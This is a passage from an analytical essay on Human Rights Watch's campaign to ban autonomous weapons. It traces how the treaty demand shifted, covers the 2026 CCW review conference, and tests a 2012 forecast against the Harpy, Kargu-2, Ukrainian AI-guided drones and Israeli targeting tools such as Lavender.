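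The ICRC's ban on targeting people is nearly the same as the campaign's. Its other ban depends on whether people can sufficiently understand, predict and explain what the weapon does, which is easier to judge than whether control is "meaningful". The ICRC was also more specific about limits on the remaining weapons. In the Chinese text of its position, the ICRC (2021) suggested using them only against objects that are military by nature and only in places with no civilians, with human supervision and timely deactivation. In 2015, Docherty had rejected a rule about populated areas as too hard to police. The ICRC also accepted that shared policy standards and good-practice guidance could complement new law.

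Paul Scharre, a security analyst, thought the ICRC had drawn on both the campaigners and the US government. He told Defense One (2021) that if the ICRC's recommendations caught on, the debate would shift to the meaning of words such as "unpredictable". In March 2026, the ICRC (2026) repeated both prohibitions and the call for limits.

### Why the demand changed

Docherty presented the duties of control as an addition to the ban. In the question-and-answer paper, she wrote that they create no exceptions to the prohibited category. They fill a gap by regulating weapons that are acceptable in design but that someone might use without control. They also cover technology that the drafters cannot foresee, and leave room for new technology that stays under human control. She did not explain, there or in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, why she now accepted regulation after arguing against it in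 2015. The press release for the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's October 2020 report, *Shared Concerns, Desire for Human Control Should Spur Regulation*, still called the proposal "a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons".

The account that nothing essential changed is right about weapons that no one can control, because Human Rights Watch still wants states to ban them. But it does not fit the two examples. The radar weapon went from forbidden to permitted with limits. The other example is a ban that applies even when humans have control, so it cannot simply restate a demand for control.

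More evidence suggests that the campaigners adapted to what states would accept. While drafting the 2019 outline, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic analysed government positions, along with legal precedent and technical publications. In August 2020 Human Rights Watch surveyed 97 countries that had taken a position. Millard (2020), in *Human Rights Watch eyes treaty banning 'killer robots'*, reported that 30 wanted an explicit ban, while most of the 97 wanted a treaty to retain human control. A treaty built around control could therefore attract a majority that a ban had not. The campaign may also have influenced states. A year later Human Rights Watch (2021) found states converging on a mix of prohibitions and regulations that "echoed" the campaign's outline.

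Adaptation explains the duties of control better than it explains the ban on targeting people, an extra demand that came from a fellow campaigner. Most likely, Human Rights Watch kept its central aim, accepted regulation because most governments preferred it, and changed its position on weapons like the radar hunter without announcing it. This is an inference from the drafting and the timing, since neither Docherty nor the organisation gave governments' preferences as the reason for accepting regulation.

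Docherty's 2015 objections to limits on use still apply, including that such limits are harder to police than a ban. In 2020 she argued that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and create a strong stigma. By the same reasoning, the limits on time and place that she proposed for all other autonomous weapons lack those advantages. The ban on targeting people reduces the harm that misuse could cause, because a misused weapon that hunts radars threatens fewer civilians than a misused heat-seeking drone. But an army might need only new software to convert a drone that recognises trucks into one that recognises people.

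Some of Docherty's proposals help. Inspectors could check minimum standards of predictability and reliability before a war, when checking is easier, and she also wanted reporting, verification and criminal penalties in national law. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, she and her colleagues pointed out that states already accept positive obligations, such as taking all feasible precautions to spare civilians and assessing the risks before exporting arms. This shows that states will agree to such duties, but in 2015 she worried about whether they would fulfil them in a war.

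### A new forum and a human rights case

By December 2021 governments had been discussing the weapons at the CCW for more than seven years, and some argued that the laws of war already covered the problem. Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied in a paper that month, *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, that the disagreement over whether existing law is adequate shows dangerous confusion about how that law applies. Their reply is a good argument for clarifying the law, though not necessarily by treaty. Human Rights Watch (2021) quoted Docherty as wanting a "dedicated treaty" to fix the shortcomings of the laws of war and update them for AI.

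Docherty was lead author of *An Agenda for Action*, a 40-page report from November 2022 on negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2022) quoted her as saying that a treaty needed "a more appropriate forum". She had written in 2020 that a few military powers were using the consensus rule to block progress. According to Radio Free (2022), the report suggested that states negotiate either through the UN General Assembly, as they had for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, or outside the UN, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions. Either route would let willing states move faster and seek a stronger treaty, but the states building the weapons might stay out. Human Rights Watch (2020) had argued that stigma could still influence those states, though the treaty would not legally bind them.

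Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), also by Docherty, keeps the 2020 structure and argues for it at greater length. Most CCW debate had been about war. Docherty expected police to use the weapons too, and human rights law restricts killing by police more tightly than the laws of war restrict killing in combat. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life. She doubted that a machine could talk someone into putting down a knife, as a police officer can. People might also behave strangely in front of a robot, which could then mistake fear for a threat. At protests it would have to distinguish violent people from peaceful ones in a moving crowd, and the threat of such machines could deter people from protesting. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, had already written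 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly.

On discrimination, Docherty cited tests of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8 per cent, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20 per cent in one system and above 34 per cent in the other two. In another test, a researcher found that a model predicted wheelchairs would move forwards and would have used force against someone travelling backwards in one. More training data only increased the confidence of its predictions. None of these systems was a weapon, and engineers might correct such errors, so this part of the case has the same weakness as the 2012 argument about what robots cannot do.

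The privacy argument does not weaken in the same way. Docherty argued that developers of AI weapons would need mass surveillance to train and test them, and that collecting so much personal data without consent would be neither necessary nor proportionate. She acknowledged that more data might reduce errors against marginalised groups, but gathering it could mean watching those groups more closely. The argument is strongest against weapons that target people, because a weapon that targets radars needs a library of radar signals rather than faces.

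Docherty also asked states to negotiate in a forum that sets firm deadlines, includes civil society and, unlike the CCW, decides by vote.

### The 2026 conference

The CCW's members had their next chance to act at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. In September, Human Rights Watch judged the final text of the CCW's expert group a sufficient basis for negotiations and asked the conference to adopt a mandate to begin them (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Four days before the conference, it warned that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

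Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters midway through the conference as 98.

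The United States had proposed five more years of expert work towards a nonbinding instrument. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments could adopt and update nonbinding rules faster, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It added that nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, and that autonomy used well can reduce the risk to civilians. These points address the 2012 claim that the machines could never comply with the law, but not the dignity argument against targeting people, which would apply even to a drone that never made a mistake.

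Russia also opposed binding rules, and advocacy groups blamed it for most of the obstruction. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to make it legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". Under the consensus rule, the United States or Russia alone could block a binding text in 2028.

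## The forecast against weapons in use

By November 2026, when diplomats met in Geneva, 14 years had passed since Docherty and her colleagues relayed the forecast that engineers could develop fully autonomous weapons between 2032 and 2042. Whether engineers have already done so depends on how one reads the term:

- The literal reading follows the 2012 definition and counts any weapon that selects and engages targets unaided.
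- The killer-robot reading counts only a mobile, offensive weapon that attacks people without meaningful human control.
- The legal-judgement reading requires a machine that can make the judgements the laws of war demand, such as telling civilians from fighters and weighing civilian deaths against military advantage.

The forecast concerned development, so one working weapon would fulfil it even if no army bought it in quantity.

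### The Harpy and the other precursors

The Israeli company IAI developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a 2021 article from The Verge that explains how it works. A crew launches it from the ground into an area where it can circle for up to nine hours. When it picks up the signal of an air-defence radar, it dives onto the radar without anyone approving that target. The long flight time matters because soldiers often switch their radars off to avoid attracting such weapons.

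Docherty and her colleagues discussed the Harpy in 2012 but classed it as a precursor to fully autonomous weapons. By their own categories, it was a human-out-of-the-loop weapon and therefore fully autonomous. On a literal reading, they were forecasting weapons that had existed for more than 20 years, and Human Rights Watch was wrong to write that such weapons did "not yet exist".

Popular Science's *Human Rights Watch Wants An International Ban On Autonomous Killer Robots* objected on the day of publication that "fully autonomous" was hard to define, let alone ban. James Vincent, who wrote the Verge article, pointed out that a loose definition would make even a landmine a killer robot. The 2012 categories can exclude landmines, which are not robots and do not search for anything, but the Harpy still falls within them.

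A better defence of Human Rights Watch is that the Harpy recognises only radar. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Vincent that a child in the street will not be carrying a powerful radar, but software that classifies images might mistake the child for a soldier. Docherty and her colleagues seem to have had machines with such software in mind. That is a sensible worry, but they did not write it into their definition.

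None of the 2012 precursors fit the killer-robot reading. The Harpy was mobile and offensive but targeted radars. Phalanx and Iron Dome fired only at incoming missiles and rockets. South Korea's border sentry robots could detect people by heat and motion, but a soldier had to order them to shoot. As late as August 2021, the Red Cross told governments, in a statement Rešlová also reprints, that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, under close supervision and away from civilians.

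### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first weapon widely reported as a possible killer robot was the Kargu-2, a quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that flies at its target and explodes. Law professor Hitoshi Nasu explained in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the drone, unlike the Harpy, is designed to attack people and can select them by classifying images.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive that Libya's Turkish-backed government launched against Khalifa Haftar's forces in March 2020. Government forces hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops with remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators.

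This is much less than the headlines about the first robot killing suggested. Because of the "or", we can't tell which machine carried out any particular attack, and a drone that can attack without a connection to its operator may still have been connected. The panel also did not report that an autonomous drone had killed anyone. It mentioned "significant casualties", which Vincent took to mean Haftar's troops, but the phrase comes straight after a reference to Haftar's air-defence systems and seems to describe those. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* made the evidence look weaker than it was by mistakenly tracing the claim to a single confidential source. The panel attached that footnote to its next sentence, which is about electronic jamming.

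Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported STM's denial that the drone had attacked autonomously. STM's chief executive told reporters that the Kargu-2 relied on "a manual operator pressing a button", according to the EurAsian Times. Yet STM had advertised onboard machine learning that could respond to targets including a "person". Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that the software was in use. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, saying that the drone could be used autonomously but that outsiders did not necessarily know whether it had been.

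Kallenborn also explained that the question is hard to settle because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is choosing the target. Proof would have to come from the drone's records or from whoever launched it, not from witnesses or video. The Libyan evidence shows that by 2020 a company was selling a drone whose capabilities, as the company described them, came close to those of a killer robot. It does not show that the drone ever attacked without a person choosing the target. The UN panel also listed a Harpy, a design from the 1980s, among the weapons that reached the government's side in the same war, and this may have been the clearest case of an autonomous weapon in Libya.

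### Drones in Ukraine

Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine have terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through its last stretch to a target. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes how this works on a Ukrainian drone that attacks other aircraft. The software highlights a possible target, usually from up to 2 kilometres away. The operator confirms it by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept". The drone then flies to the target by itself, though the pilot can still control the thrust and detonate the charge. Ordinary attack drones work much the same way. Because a person selects the target and the machine carries out the attack, these drones do not meet even the literal reading.

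Armies want the software because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study from March 2025, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. One or two drones could then do what had taken eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high ones. A "hit" could also mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. Even a much smaller gain would be worth the $50 to $100 that a guidance module costs, according to The Decoder's price for one already in mass production.

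In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) cited an analyst's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. If guided drones hit 75 per cent of the time and the rest 15 per cent, raising the guided share from zero to half would triple the average hit rate to 45 per cent. It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that share, but the newsletter Trench Art dated large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing ones. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reported in August that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with the operator.

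CSIS concluded that people still made the decisions to attack and that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". It defined autonomy strictly, as a machine's ability to pursue goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. It was more cautious about weapon systems, saying that they "typically" did not find, select and engage targets independently, which allows for exceptions. Reports of two such exceptions appeared in the summer of 2026.

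The first account came from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer who spoke to New Scientist. According to the retelling in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), the Ukrainians sent drones into a designated area near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones lost contact with their operators, then searched for targets, assessed them and attacked. People later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers in the area. Kokhanovskyi has a stake in the technology, and he inferred the killings from these remains, in a place where other weapons were also in use. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, reported only that the drones may have killed people.

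The other report, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola 2026), says that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module with unencrypted object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage. This is better physical evidence than anyone produced from Libya. But terminal guidance needs a similar module and software, so the parts alone cannot show whether a person had already picked the target.

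The Associated Press, in a summary of the Geneva conference carried by ABC News, wrote that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently had been deployed in "some select instances" but not widely. Activists who want a treaty have a strong incentive to describe the weapons as common, so this account is fairly good evidence that the weapons are not common.

On the killer-robot reading, the forecast has probably come true early. If Kokhanovskyi's account is right, it came true in about 2024, eight years before the earliest date in the forecast. Since 2016, Human Rights Watch has used "meaningful human control" to mean control over the target in each attack. The Ukrainians chose only the area, though that could be called a form of control. The main reason for doubt is that every report of an autonomous killing depends on an interested party or on inference from wreckage.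 The forecast was only about whether engineers could build such a weapon, and there is less doubt about that.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's best-known AI systems in the Gaza war are decision-support systems, which propose targets for people to approve but do not fire at them. Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed four of the Israeli military's digital tools, using official statements, media reports, interviews and data that the military had apparently published by mistake. It could not establish when and where the military had used them.

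Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to Human Rights Watch, it probably works by "positive unlabeled learning". Engineers start with people the military already suspects, and the algorithm looks for their characteristics in surveillance data about everyone else. A 2021 book by the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggests that sharing a chat group with a suspect or frequently changing phones might raise a person's score. Officers then set the score above which a person can become a target.

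The Gospel produces lists of structures to attack, reportedly including tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures whose destruction is supposed to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerts operators when the phone of someone already marked as a target reaches a particular place, often the family home.

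Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the results. The Israeli magazine +972, which revealed Lavender in April 2024, quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to make sure the target was a man. Sylvia (2025) likewise cited media reports of a perfunctory check lasting less than a minute, and noted that the military had not let outsiders examine the systems. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, described such tools as a very preliminary part of targeting. Both accounts could be true of different units or weeks of the war, but without access to the records, nobody outside the military can say how common the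 20-second check was.

If the reports are accurate, the officers were close to the "rubber stamp" that Thurnher had warned about. The 2012 definition did cover weapons with nominal supervision, but Docherty and her colleagues wrote that clause for on-the-loop weapons, which attack unless someone stops them. With Lavender, no strike happens unless one person orders it and another carries it out. Human Rights Watch also concluded in 2024 that the tools are "not autonomous weapon systems", because a human decides separately whether to attack.

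The classification seems right, but the 2012 clause is worded as if selecting a target and attacking it go together. In Gaza, according to critical accounts, a machine did most of the selecting, but people carried out all the attacks. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the tools raise similar problems, since nobody can check how the machine-learning systems reach their results and people tend to trust them too much. The accountability gap is narrower than with a robot, because identifiable people set the threshold, approved the names and chose the bombs. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reported that the army chose to use unguided bombs on what an intelligence officer called "garbage targets", to save expensive ones.

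The US military's use of Maven, Palantir's targeting system, against Iran in 2026 is the same kind of case. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many people presumably worked in parallel and may have had longer for each target.

### Whether machines can make the legal judgements

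Lavender and the Gospel do part of the work of deciding who or what is a military target, a job the laws of war assign to the attacker. Human Rights Watch argued that Lavender's method is inadequate for this because the law presumes that people are civilians, while the algorithm marks them as suspects for behaviour that may be entirely innocent. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

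The software on drones is more limited. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips. A drone operator told The Gaze that his system recognised types of vehicle, including cars, trucks and motorcycles. Recognising a motorcycle does not establish whether its rider is a soldier. Discussing the retreating troops in Libya, Nasu also pointed out that an attacker must spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software might detect that a soldier has dropped his rifle, but not that he is unconscious or too badly injured to let go of it.

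Nasu thought a commander could avoid most of the problem of distinction by using the Kargu-2 only where no civilians were expected. The commander would then make the judgement instead of the machine. No weapon reported in Libya, Ukraine or Gaza has met the legal-judgement reading of the forecast. But the most capable AI models of 2026 reason far better than anything that runs on a drone's chip, so these weapons are a poor guide to what engineers could build by 2042. The forecast therefore remains open on this reading.

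### The other expectations

In 2012 Human Rights Watch called the United States a leader in the technology and also named China, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom. It did not mention Turkey, where STM built the Kargu-2, or Ukraine, where Kokhanovskyi's trial took place. The United States has been a leader in targeting software such as Maven, and the module in the Russian drone came from an American company. But the first reports of machines selecting human targets came from wars fought with other countries' drones.

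Docherty and her colleagues also pointed to two large stealth aircraft, the American X-47B and the British Taranis, as signs of where the technology was going. Both were experimental and neither entered service. The US Navy turned its plans for a carrier-based combat drone into a project for a refuelling tanker. The weapons that came closest to the forecast were small, cheap and expendable, and Ukrainian engineers built much of the software for them from open-source code. The motive for autonomy also differed from the one the US Air Force had expected, because the weak point in Ukraine was the radio link rather than people.

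The warning about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer even when other evidence contradicts it, seems to have held up better. The reports of 20-second checks fit it, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that commanders wanted more targets and officers had no time to check them. Israeli officers have said that their tools produce in days as many targets as once took a year. Under that pressure, even an officer who distrusted the computer might approve a name just as quickly.

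The expectation that one person would oversee many drones had not come true by March 2025. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms, and none in which drones communicated and adapted together. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines by remote control.

Human Rights Watch eventually stopped writing that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". Common Dreams (2015) still used the phrase in April 2015, when reporting on *Mind the Gap*. Docherty's 2020 treaty proposal already covered weapons in service, so the change probably came between those dates. The organisation switched to a broader term at the same time, and it never had to say whether the weapons it forecast in 2012 now existed.
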